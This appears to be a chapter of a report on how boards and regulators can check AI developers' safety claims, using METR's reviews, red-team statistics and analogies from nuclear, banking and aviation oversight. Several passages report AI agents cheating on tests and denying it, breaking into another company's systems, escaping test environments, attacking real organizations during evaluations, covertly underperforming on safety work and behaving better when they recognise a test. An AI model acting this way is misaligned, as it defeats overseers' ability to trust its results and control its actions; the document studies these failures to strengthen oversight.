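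Another difference is that many auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers, while specialists who review AI developers are more likely to make honest mistakes or soften a criticism. Extra pay for accuracy doesn't help when nobody knows the right answer. Finally, Gujarat's regulator had real powers. About one plant in ten had lost its water or electricity at least once in the year before the study, so plants had reason to fear a truthful report. If no overseer will act on an adviser's findings, more honest advice may not change what a developer does.

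### Advisers in nuclear power, finance and the EU

The United States has used expert advisers on reactor safety since the start of commercial nuclear power. In 1956 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the Atomic Energy Commission that there was too little information to be sure that a proposed reactor near Detroit, later called Fermi 1, could operate there without danger to the public. The commission approved construction anyway and did not publish the letter. Congress responded in 1957 by establishing the committee by law and requiring it to make its reports on reactor applications public.

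Fermi 1 suffered a partial fuel meltdown in 1966 when a loose metal plate blocked the flow of coolant, but nobody was hurt. The accident doesn't prove that the committee was right, and the committee had said only that the evidence was inadequate. The lasting change was that a regulator could no longer quietly overrule its advisers. During reviews of two large plants in 1966, the committee pressed regulators on whether a containment building would hold if the core melted, and regulators later demanded better emergency cooling.

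The committee now advises the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which appoints its members. It reports to the commissioners rather than to the staff who review applications, so it can disagree with both the staff and the company. It has no veto. Overseers can also limit an adviser whose advice they find inconvenient, and an executive order of May 2025 directed the commission to reduce the committee to the minimum that the law requires.

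American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, spend days or weeks watching how a plant runs and then grade it. The institute keeps its reports confidential, which probably helps people speak more freely. Its power comes from the other utilities, whose executives know that an accident at one plant could close every plant, and from an insurer that takes the grades into account.

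Years of warnings from the institute's peer reviewers were not enough to correct poor practices at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The warnings were confidential and went to the managers responsible for the problem. In 1987, federal regulators shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Early in 1988, the institute sent the plant's owner a scathing assessment of its senior management. The company's president resigned, and its chairman retired earlier than planned.

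British financial regulators can order a "skilled person" review under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. The regulator defines the questions and either appoints the reviewer or approves the firm's choice. The firm pays, but the report goes to the regulator. One such review examined how Royal Bank of Scotland had treated struggling small businesses. The reviewers found widespread inappropriate treatment, but they did not find that the bank had deliberately pushed viable businesses into distress, which was the critics' most serious allegation. In November 2016 the bank announced refunds of fees and a new complaints process, at an expected cost of about £400 million.

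The regulator at first published only summaries. A parliamentary committee released the full report in February 2018, after a leak. The case suggests that a review can still be sound when the firm pays for it, if the regulator controls its scope. It also suggests that Parliament, which has its own oversight role, may struggle to obtain the full report.

The EU AI Act borrows from several of these arrangements. The European Commission appoints a scientific panel of independent experts, who can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if they suspect that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk. The Commission can then appoint outside experts to evaluate the model and require the developer to give them access, including to source code if necessary. A developer that refuses risks a fine. On paper, this gives a nonexpert regulator nearly everything it could want from an adviser, because the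 developer doesn't control who the experts are, what they can examine or who reads their findings. However, the enforcement powers are only four months old, and the Commission doesn't yet have a record that would show how well the arrangement works.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

The nonprofit METR is the closest thing AI has to an established outside reviewer. It isn't quite an independent technical adviser in the sense used here, because it works by agreement with the developers and reports to the public rather than to a board or regulator. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has the power to request a review, and a review done at its request would come closer.

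METR's funding is unlikely to compromise its independence. It relies on donations, and refuses funding from AI companies and gifts from employees of the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free computing credit ("tokens") from developers, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR can therefore easily afford to offend a developer, but it still needs the developer's cooperation to do its work.

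For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk, which covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, METR saw unredacted drafts and received further evidence in writing and in conversation. It agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 could in theory be doing simple "instinctual" reasoning toward bad ends that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. METR acknowledged that its methods at the time would not have held up against a developer that set out to game the review.

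The next review, of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, shows in unusual detail what a reviewer can change. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a draft with a small METR team on 11 February, and METR asked for clarification on more than two dozen points. METR sent its criticisms on 25 February, and Anthropic returned a revised report on 3 March. METR then withdrew two objections it had rated significant and six it had rated minor.

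Anthropic had argued that dangerous goals would mainly arise during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model is rewarded for success at tasks. One of METR's significant objections was that such goals could also come from earlier stages. METR published its reviews of both versions and recommended reading the earlier one, which shows what Anthropic was originally prepared to argue. Boards should ask their advisers for reviews of both versions, since a final report that everyone agrees on doesn't show how much the adviser had to correct.

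Anthropic's private answers also affected METR's assessment. Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for any that might reward a model for seeking power, and it told METR that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Its staff had then looked through the unscanned tasks and found nothing more worrying than in the rest, which reassured METR considerably. Anthropic also disclosed flaws in an experiment on covert sabotage, which meant the model was probably less capable than the published score implied. This made METR slightly less worried about that result but slightly more worried about undetected mistakes in the other experiments.

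METR agreed with the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible". A director who asked only whether METR agreed would have heard yes. But METR's verdict was "uncertain" on one of the four main supporting claims, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be capable of hiding bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR thought the model might recognize the artificial test scenarios, and it did not think Anthropic's staff survey could reliably detect worrying new abilities. It would also have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for several weeks without a major incident.

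Anthropic had the right to redact METR's review and to veto its publication. It did not veto the review, and its only redaction reworded a minor point about how the company had changed its training. Anthropic also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way. This weakened the veto, because people would have noticed if no review had appeared. Seven months later, Anthropic had the same two powers over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reported no redactions. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it solely on Anthropic's internal report. They expected later engagements to have different terms, because Anthropic had since announced a new policy on independent evaluators.

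### The four-company report and its successor

Between those two reviews, METR tried a different arrangement for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May. The four companies that answered its pilot questionnaire (Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) also gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one that none of them had the right to approve.

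METR mainly examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected agents to gain that ability within months. No developer had an obvious interest in publishing such a finding about itself.

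METR also said plainly that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability, and listed the compromises:

- Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information.
- Companies could redact or anonymize their own non-public information, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.
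- METR set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, partly to protect its working relationships.
- It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.
- It tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

The last item would bother a regulator most, since a regulator supervising four developers needs to know which one is worst. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure may damage the evidence most. If six companies joined such an exercise and the two with the worst results withdrew, readers would see four fairly good results and no sign of the other two. All four companies named in METR's report stayed to the end, but a reader cannot tell from the report alone whether a fifth had left.

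These compromises resemble the pressures on Gujarat's auditors. METR takes no fees, but it risks losing access much as an auditor there risked losing a client. The remedy is also similar, in that someone other than the developer must be able to grant access and keep it open, as the EU AI Act allows.

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but the assessment it published in November covered only Anthropic and a narrower subject, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff on the work for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025,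 though METR would not have been surprised by a multiple near 1.3 or 3. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

METR read the private version of Anthropic's August report and found a discrepancy that no outside reader could have seen. The public version said that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public sentence may have been accurate,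 but a legislator who read it would probably have imagined a much smaller number.

This time Anthropic could redact material, and METR could disclose the redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The public therefore has METR's conclusion and a list of the gaps, but must take METR's word for what the missing evidence shows. The concern about competitors does not apply to Anthropic's directors, who could ask to see all the evidence.

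Advisers need the same kind of access at short notice after serious incidents. In July 2026, after OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test, METR urged developers to log such incidents. It also urged them to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the investigations, according to The Decoder. Anthropic had reported similar cases in which Claude agents escaped their test environments to cheat. By early December, METR's home page featured its own brief investigation of the Hugging Face incident but no equivalent report on the Claude incidents.

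The table compares the terms of these arrangements.

| Reviewer | Who selects it | Who pays | Developer's or firm's control over the report | Who reads it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US reactor safeguards committee | The regulator | The regulator | None | The regulator and the public |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | The industry's own body | Utilities, jointly | No veto, but the report stays confidential | The plant's owner |
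| UK skilled person | The regulator, or the firm with its approval | The firm | Can comment on drafts | The regulator |
| Experts under the EU AI Act | The Commission | The Commission | No veto | The Commission |
| METR, March 2026 | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Donors | Redaction and veto | The public |
| METR, May 2026 | METR and four companies, by agreement | Donors | Redaction and silent exit | The companies and the public |
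| METR, November 2026 | METR and Anthropic, by agreement | Donors | Redaction, which METR can disclose | The public |

### How much assurance to ask for

When outside experts have reviewed a model, a director needs to know how thorough the review was. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe this. The scale was written for auditors, but an overseer can use it just as well when hiring an adviser.

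| Level | What the reviewer does | Feasible now? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | Yes; the best current practice |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and covers a fuller range of systems and procedures | Not yet |
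| AAL-4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet |

The scale is also a rough guide to which false claims a reviewer will miss. At AAL-1, she can catch a conclusion that goes beyond its evidence, as METR did repeatedly. She will probably miss a claim based on data the company has falsified or withheld, because she takes most of the data on trust. Even at AAL-2, she could not rule out determined deception. Nobody has measured how often false claims pass review at any level, so a board should not treat a rating such as AAL-2 as a probability that false claims will be caught.

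Even AAL-4 covers only deception by the company, not by a model that hides an ability from its developer. An adviser checking capability claims is therefore most useful when she can design and run her own tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of only validating the company's.

Brundage and his coauthors also want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping around, and observe a cooling-off period before moving between auditing and industry. Boards would receive the full, unredacted report. It would list the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and a conclusion would lapse if its conditions changed. For instance, a favorable review of a filter would expire once the company exempted a group of users. Brundage works at an organization that promotes AI auditing, and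 several of the other contributors work for evaluators that could gain business from it. The proposal nevertheless includes a body that would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are leading AI developers, supports outside assessment "where appropriate" and as a complement to internal work. It lists three uses: confirming the developer's own assessment, testing the model by different methods, and supplying expertise that the developer lacks. It says assessors should receive only the minimum information necessary. In the Forum's account, developers decide when to bring in assessors and how thorough the assessment should be, depending on the model, its intended use and the risk.

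Some of the Forum's reasons are good. Few organizations can do this work well, assessors' methods are hard to compare, and a document describing how to defeat a safeguard could help an attacker. The Forum also acknowledges that reading documents has limits, because they describe how a system is supposed to work, which may not match how it runs.

The main disagreement is over who decides whether a review is needed. The Forum suggests that a limited check may be enough for a model far from any dangerous threshold, with more independent testing for models close to one. But the developer's own evaluation usually determines how close the model is. If that evaluation misses a dangerous capability, the developer will classify the model as low-risk and order the lighter review, which makes its false safety claim less likely to be independently tested. A board can avoid relying on the developer's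 classification by bringing in its adviser before management reports the results, and by having her examine a random sample of the models classified as low-risk.

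## Watching red-team tests

When an adviser runs her own tests, the board still hears the results secondhand. Directors and regulators can also attend, or send someone, while a red team attacks the system. In an *observed red-team test*, the overseer reads the rules beforehand, watches the attempts or a live record of them, and keeps her own count of the results. She later compares her count with the developer's report. She can do all this without understanding the attacks.

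A staged demonstration can look much like a real test, but the presenter decides what the visitors see. The blood-testing company Theranos pricked the fingers of prospective investors and gave them results that appeared to come from its own compact analyzer. According to a complaint the US Securities and Exchange Commission filed in 2018, the company often ran the visitors' blood on other manufacturers' machines because its own could not perform all the tests it offered. A visitor who had chosen the test herself and followed the sample to the machine could have discovered this without knowing any chemistry.

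A demonstration can mislead even if nobody cheats. If a developer types ten dangerous requests and its filter blocks them all, the board still doesn't know whether the filter would block others.

An overseer who has watched part of a red-team test can check the written summary against what she saw. The summary covers far more attempts than anyone could watch, but it includes only what its writer chose to keep. A reader who is told that "outside experts found no critical weaknesses in two weeks" does not know how many attempts the experts made, or whether someone downgraded a critical weakness to a serious one.

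### What a nonexpert can judge

| What to check | What to find out | A sign of trouble |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules | Which methods, targets and versions of the model are off limits | A limit that real attackers would ignore |
| Time and budget | How many people, hours and dollars the attackers have | Attackers still making progress when time runs out |
| Success | How the rules define it, and who applies the definition | Developer's staff reclassify a success afterward |
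| Stopping | Who can pause or end the test, and for what reasons | The test ends early and nobody records why |
| Reporting | Whether every successful attack appears in the report | The report lists fewer attempts or successes than the observer counted |

A nonexpert cannot tell whether the attackers are skilled, so she needs her technical adviser to help choose them. She can speak to the attackers without the developer present and ask what they would have tried with another month. A long, specific answer suggests that the test was too short.

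### What a run of failed attacks proves

Suppose every attempt has the same chance *p* of getting past a safeguard, and one attempt's outcome doesn't affect another's. The chance that all *n* attempts fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, the highest success rate that is still reasonably plausible after *n* failed attempts and no successes. The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

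| Attempts, all failed | 95% upper bound on the success rate | Successes in 10,000 attempts at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 14% | about 1,400 |
| 100 | 3% | about 300 |
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

At a 1% success rate, an attacker who tries 300 times has a 95% chance of getting through at least once. A test in which every attack failed is therefore not very reassuring if real attackers will make as many attempts as the testers did.

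The bound also assumes that the attempts are independent. If a tester sends 300 variations on ten ideas, and all the variations on an idea fail for the same reason, she has made closer to ten attempts than 300. With ten attempts, the upper bound would be 26%.

A more serious problem is that real attackers may differ from the testers. Suppose capable generalists make all 300 attempts, while one real attacker in a hundred is a specialist with an even chance of success. The generalists could keep failing for years. But a group of 1,000 real attackers would include about ten specialists, and at least one of them would almost certainly succeed. More attempts by the same testers lower the bound on the success rate only for attackers like them. A director who reads "300 failed attempts" should ask who made them before calculating a bound.

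### Checking records at random

Nobody can watch every attempt in a test that runs overnight on thousands of computers, but an overseer can ask for the complete log and check entries at random. If a share *p* of the entries is faulty, a random sample of *n* entries will include at least one faulty entry with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For example, suppose a company says that a second engineer approved every change to its filter, but 5% of the changes have no approval. A director who checks 30 random changes has a 79% chance of finding at least one unapproved change, and checking 59 raises that chance to 95%. If only 1% of changes lack approval, checking 30 gives her a 26% chance, and she would need to check about 300 to reach 95%.

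With 30 records and a 5% fault rate, the false-pass rate is 21%. If all 60 false claims in the earlier invented example had faults this common, and true claims always passed, the check would reduce the chance that an accepted claim is false from 6.6% to 1.5%. It would take perhaps an afternoon.

She has to draw the sample herself, from a list she has reason to think is complete, and recognize a fault when she sees one. If she notices only half of the faulty records, her chance of finding at least one in a sample of 30 falls from 79% to 53%. A missing signature is easy to recognize, but subtle misbehavior by a model is harder to spot in a transcript, so she should give the transcripts to her adviser.

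### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

American nuclear regulators have supervised mock attacks for decades. From 1991 to 2001 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ran "force-on-force" exercises, in which attackers tried to reach a plant's vital equipment and guards tried to stop them. The best account of these exercises is *Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, a 2003 study by Congress's audit office, the GAO, which reviewed all 80 evaluation reports.

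The NRC gave plants up to 12 months' notice so they could assemble a second team of guards to protect the site during the exercise. Many plants also used the time to strengthen their defenses with more guards, training or barriers.

| Defenses during the evaluation | Evaluations | Attackers won at least one exercise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stronger than usual | 45 | 10 (22%) |
| As described in the plant's security plan | 35 | 19 (54%) |

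If the 45 had failed at the 54% rate, about 24 would have failed instead of 10. On that assumption, preparation hid 14 of 24 failures, a false-pass rate of nearly 60%. This estimate is rough because plants chose whether to prepare, and those that did may have been stronger or weaker to begin with.

The reports also understated how much the plants had prepared for the tests. They recorded extra guards in 11 evaluations, but an NRC official told GAO that plants had used more guards than their plans called for in 52 of the first 55, with an average of 80% more. Anyone with a copy of the plan could have discovered this by counting the guards.

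The exercises were too easy in other ways. The attackers were often off-duty guards or plant managers, and some had an interest in seeing the defenders win. The official in charge also said that the NRC had not given attackers some of the capabilities that plants were supposed to withstand, because attackers who had them would have won too often and the program might not have survived. No law required the exercises, and the plants took part voluntarily. An overseer whose test depends on the developer's voluntary cooperation may feel the same pressure to keep it easy.

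Even so, these exercises revealed far more than the plants' own reports. Attackers won at least once in 29 of the 80 evaluations. None of the 104 plants identified a security problem in its quarterly self-assessments to the NRC between the start of 2001 and the middle of 2003, although the rules required plants to report only the most serious problems.

The NRC rebuilt the program after the attacks of September 2001, with trained attackers, laser equipment to register hits, and an inspection of each site every three years instead of about every eight. For GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006), the auditors watched three of the new inspections. Much of what they criticized took no expertise to see:

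- Attacks usually began soon after the agreed window opened, so guards could guess when to expect them.
- During a safety walk before one exercise, an employee made gestures that may have shown the guards which equipment the attackers would try to reach.
- At one site, the referees included volunteers from the plant with no security background, and the NRC could not reach a firm conclusion about the result.
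- Each exercise ended when the guards stopped the attackers, so if they did so early, nobody learned whether the inner defenses worked.

The plant with the inconclusive result had to take the test again, and it passed. It told the auditors that it had spent another $37 million on security in the six months between the two inspections.

By 2006 the NRC was giving 8 to 12 weeks' notice of its exercises. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* puts the notice period at about six weeks. The group, a frequent critic of the industry, accepts that notice reduces surprise but considers it necessary. The NRC also cites safety as a reason for it. The Department of Energy deals with sites' preparation in a better way than abolishing notice. It warns its own nuclear sites up to a year ahead, but any improvement a site makes for the exercise becomes part of its permanent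 security plan, and inspectors return to check. A board could tell an AI developer that any filter it tightens before a test must stay that way afterward.

According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, which also covers two fuel facilities, the guards' performance was effective in 30 of the 33 exercises in 2025, marginal in one and ineffective in two. The NRC plans to stop running the exercises after 2028 and instead observe one that each plant conducts. Its inspectors will still be able to count the guards and check the timing, but if the plants also design the attacks, the exercises could be closer to demonstrations than tests.

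### Tests of banks

British financial regulators have used a scheme called CBEST since 2014, according to the Bank of England's guide. Testers imitate criminals, hostile states or malicious insiders and attack a financial firm's live systems. Specialist intelligence providers judge which attacks would be plausible and severe, so the firm cannot choose only those it is ready for.

The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* (2025) covers 13 assessments, in which the attackers used 469 successful tactics, or about 36 per firm. This shows that the attackers made real progress, but it can't be read as a success rate, because the regulators don't say how many tactics failed and a single break-in can involve many steps. The firms' own scores for gathering and using threat intelligence exceeded their targets in every category. Those scores measure something narrower than defense, so both findings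 can be true, but a director who saw only the scores would have been too confident in the firm's defenses.

The regulators publish the common weaknesses without naming firms, and suggest that boards use them when questioning their own managers. They also recommend that firms check whether a repair has reduced the risk, not just whether someone has made it.

The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, makes similar tests compulsory for financial firms that authorities select. These firms must undergo a "threat-led" test of their live systems, normally every three years, with an attack phase of at least 12 weeks. A small control team inside the firm knows about the test, but the staff who defend its systems do not, which largely solves the problem of advance notice. The largest banks must use outside testers. The authority follows the test,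 receives a summary of the findings and a plan for repairs, and certifies that the firm carried out the test properly, whether or not the attackers succeeded.

### Covert tests at airports

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a red team after the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988. Its four to eight members traveled to airports and tried to get fake bombs and other test objects past security. In Frankfurt in 1996, they planned 60 tests of checked-bag screening. Screeners missed the fake bomb in all of the first 13 suitcases, and the FAA paused the tests to give the airlines time to improve. When the team returned a few months later, the screeners missed another 18 out of 18, according to a letter to the president from the Office of Special Counsel (2003), which handles disclosures by federal whistleblowers. With 31 misses and no detections, the true detection rate was probably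 no higher than 9%.

The FAA's local offices ran their own tests under standard rules, which were intended to be fair to the airlines and required a fake bomb that an X-ray operator could easily see. The red team hid its fake bombs as a terrorist might. The DOT Office of Inspector General (2002), the Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, found that the red team had reported high failure rates throughout its existence. The FAA considered these results unsuitable as grounds for fines because the team's methods went beyond the standard rules, so airlines faced penalties only for failing the local offices' easier tests.

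Bogdan Dzakovic, who had been on the FAA's red team for seven years, told the commission investigating the September 11 attacks that the team had breached security up to 90% of the time and that the FAA had suppressed its warnings (*Statement of Bogdan Dzakovic*, 2003). The inspector general found no evidence of deliberate suppression, but did find that FAA headquarters had not tracked whether anyone fixed the problems the team found.

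Dzakovic also objected to a 1999 order to notify local FAA managers before testing explosive-detection machines. The inspector general found that the machines failed slightly more often after the order than before. Dzakovic replied that most of his colleagues had ignored the order and that the test objects had become harder to detect, so the comparison proves little. The notice was also much weaker than the notice a nuclear plant gets, since it went to government employees and did not include the exact date.

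The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) took over airport screening after the September 11 attacks. In 2015 ABC News reported that its screeners had failed 67 of 70 covert tests. In *TSA*, his testimony to Congress as the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, Roth (2015) called that year's results "disappointing and troubling". He said that auditors with no special knowledge or training had run the tests at eight airports. The department and the congressional committee received the classified report. *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) reported that when inspectors tested checkpoints again, screeners, equipment or procedures failed more than half the time.

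The 2015 tests are somewhat encouraging for an overseer who has no expert attackers. If amateurs get through, she knows the safeguard claim is false without any debate about how skilled real attackers are, though she learns very little if the amateurs fail.

The TSA later had two groups carry out the same covert tests, one from headquarters and one from each airport's staff. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compares their results, using about 12,000 tests from fiscal year 2017 and 3,600 from the first half of 2018. In checkpoint tests, the local testers consistently recorded higher detection rates than the headquarters testers. The gap was larger than the TSA allows for data it considers reliable.

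Screeners passed every local test that the auditors observed but failed many of the headquarters tests. The auditors found some likely reasons for the difference. At one airport, the official in charge of the local tests stood at the checkpoint during them. At another, a screener said that staff often knew about a test because the testers always used the same bag. A director who visits an AI company's monitoring team on the day of a test could reveal it just as easily. She should watch a live record from somewhere else, or let the team believe she has come for another reason.

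### Government tests of AI models

OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. It also said that Britain's AI Security Institute had sent it more than a dozen reports on its biological safeguards. In both cases the institutes reported their findings to OpenAI, and the public learned of them from OpenAI's own account.

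The American institute expanded its testing on 5 May 2026 through new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), it had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* reports that the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may supply models with reduced safeguards or none. A director who reads that the government has tested a model should ask which version it received. A test of a model without safeguards is evidence of what the model can do, but not of whether the safeguards work.

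*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the British institute checked five leading models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five had cheated, and most would not admit it when asked. Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is. A nonexpert can at least ask who decides that a model has completed a task, and whether that person reads a random sample of the transcripts or relies on the final score.

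More seriously, the institute disclosed in August that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had attacked "real people and organizations" during its tests, according to *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026). The institute had given AI agents internet access so they would have the same tools as a real attacker, and in a small number of runs the agents went beyond their task.

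The AI Security Institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests and listed its repairs in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). By 1 October it had tightened controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring of tests and reassessed their design, and could resume most of its work. An outsider with no knowledge of cybersecurity might have found the gap in monitoring in July by asking who was watching each run and who could stop it.

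Lack of access is a larger weakness. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) described reports in September that the British institute would not get to test the companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The companies may have had good reasons to hesitate so soon after the August incident. But when testing is voluntary, a developer can avoid a bad result by not taking part, so a regulator should publish refusals along with results.

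Specialists at the institutes and the companies ran and watched these tests. Directors and legislators more often see a short passage in a system card, which the developer writes. A board can ask management for everything the institute sent the company and compare it with that passage. If the institute reported twelve weaknesses and the developer mentions only two in the system card, the directors can ask about the other ten.

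### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. An observer in the laboratory could have checked every instrument and still recorded a pass. Researchers uncovered the problem by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

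Evaluation awareness can have the same effect without anyone at the company intending it. Test scenarios often look artificial, and a model that has learned to tell them from ordinary work may behave better in them. It may also do worse on purpose when testers measure a dangerous ability. In either case, honest testers can follow every rule and still report a reassuring result that does not apply to ordinary use.

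Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 2% of other situations. If it recognizes none of 300 test scenarios, testers have only a 0.2% chance of seeing no misbehavior. If it recognizes 90% of them, that chance rises to 55%. A director who saw no misbehavior and applied the 3/*n* rule would conclude that the model misbehaves at most 1% of the time, half the true rate. Adding scenarios will not help if the model recognizes all of them.

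METR's main disagreement with Anthropic over the sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 arose from evaluation awareness. METR also knew of some minor misbehavior that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, which suggested that they might have missed more. METR recommended deeper investigation of evaluation awareness and of whether the model could disguise misaligned reasoning.

A model's effort may also depend on the work's apparent purpose. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it.

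Developers can search transcripts for remarks by the model that it is being tested, and a director can ask how often these occur and whether the model behaves differently when they do. A low count is only mildly reassuring, because a model may recognize a test without mentioning it. She can learn more by asking for the rate of a particular kind of misbehavior in the tests and comparing it with the rate in a random sample of ordinary use, with users' names removed. If the rate is clearly higher in ordinary use, the tests make the model look better behaved than it is.

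## Metrics and pass marks fixed in advance

A director who asks for misbehavior rates from both tests and ordinary use has to decide how large a difference would worry her. If she decides after seeing both figures, management can argue that any difference is small enough. With a *pre-registered metric*, the developer records the method and pass mark with the overseer before anyone knows the result.

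Several familiar measures do only part of this. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks that produces a score, like the science questions in GPQA, but nobody has to decide beforehand which score would be too high. A *performance indicator* is a figure that managers follow over time, such as the share of harmful requests a filter blocks each month, but there is often no set response if it gets worse. Crossing a threshold in a safety framework does have consequences, but developers often define thresholds in words. Anthropic's CB-2 level, at which a model would functionally replace rare experts, does not match any single score. Someone has to choose a test for it, and a developer that chooses after seeing several results can pick a test its model passed.

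### What to record

The table shows what a board might record for a hypothetical claim that a new model cannot help a novice with dangerous laboratory work on viruses.

| What to fix | Invented example | What the developer could do otherwise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | The version the company plans to release, with its safeguards off | Test an earlier, weaker version |
| Method | 200 unpublished questions about laboratory problems | Drop the questions the model answered best |
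| Effort | Three engineers spend four weeks improving the model's score, and it gets ten attempts per question | Stop after a quick try |
| Pass mark | The model solves no more than 50 questions | Decide afterward that 70 is still safe |
| Scorer | A laboratory that the board selects | Mark borderline answers as wrong |
| Failure | The release waits until the board votes again | Repeat the test until the model passes |

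The effort put into testing matters more here than in most fields. A drug company wants its drug to do well in a trial, but a developer claiming that its model lacks a dangerous capability wants the model to do badly, and the easiest way to get a low score is not to try very hard. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, a single attempt will usually miss the ability, while ten independent attempts will reveal it about 65% of the time.

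The number of questions also affects the false-pass rate. Suppose a dangerous model would solve 30% of such questions and a safe one 20%, and a model passes if it solves no more than a quarter. With 20 questions, the dangerous model passes 42% of the time and the safe one 80%. With 200 questions, the dangerous model passes about 7% of the time and the safe one about 97%. A nonexpert can insist on a long test, but she can't tell whether a quarter is the right pass mark, so she needs her technical adviser to propose one and explain the basis for it.

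### Picking the best of ten

If an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing any one test by luck, a developer that runs ten independent tests and reports only the best result has about a 40% chance of reporting a pass (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

| Tests the developer can choose from | Chance that an unsafe model passes at least one |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |

In the invented example from earlier sections, management has approved 855 true claims and 60 false ones. Suppose true claims pass a single test 95% of the time. An accepted claim then has a 0.4% chance of being false if the test is fixed in advance, and a 2.7% chance if the developer can pick the best of ten tests.

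Real tests overlap, so ten of them usually give a developer less freedom than this. But the developer can also choose among prompts, scoring rules, model versions and stopping dates, often without anyone noticing the choice. Requiring a pass on all ten tests would reject too many safe models, because a safe model that passes each test 95% of the time would fail at least one 40% of the time. The board should therefore also record how the developer will combine the results.

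### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers once had the same freedom. A trial of a heart drug might measure deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and a dozen other things, and researchers could decide afterward which to present as the main result. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov now requires them to name their primary outcome in advance.

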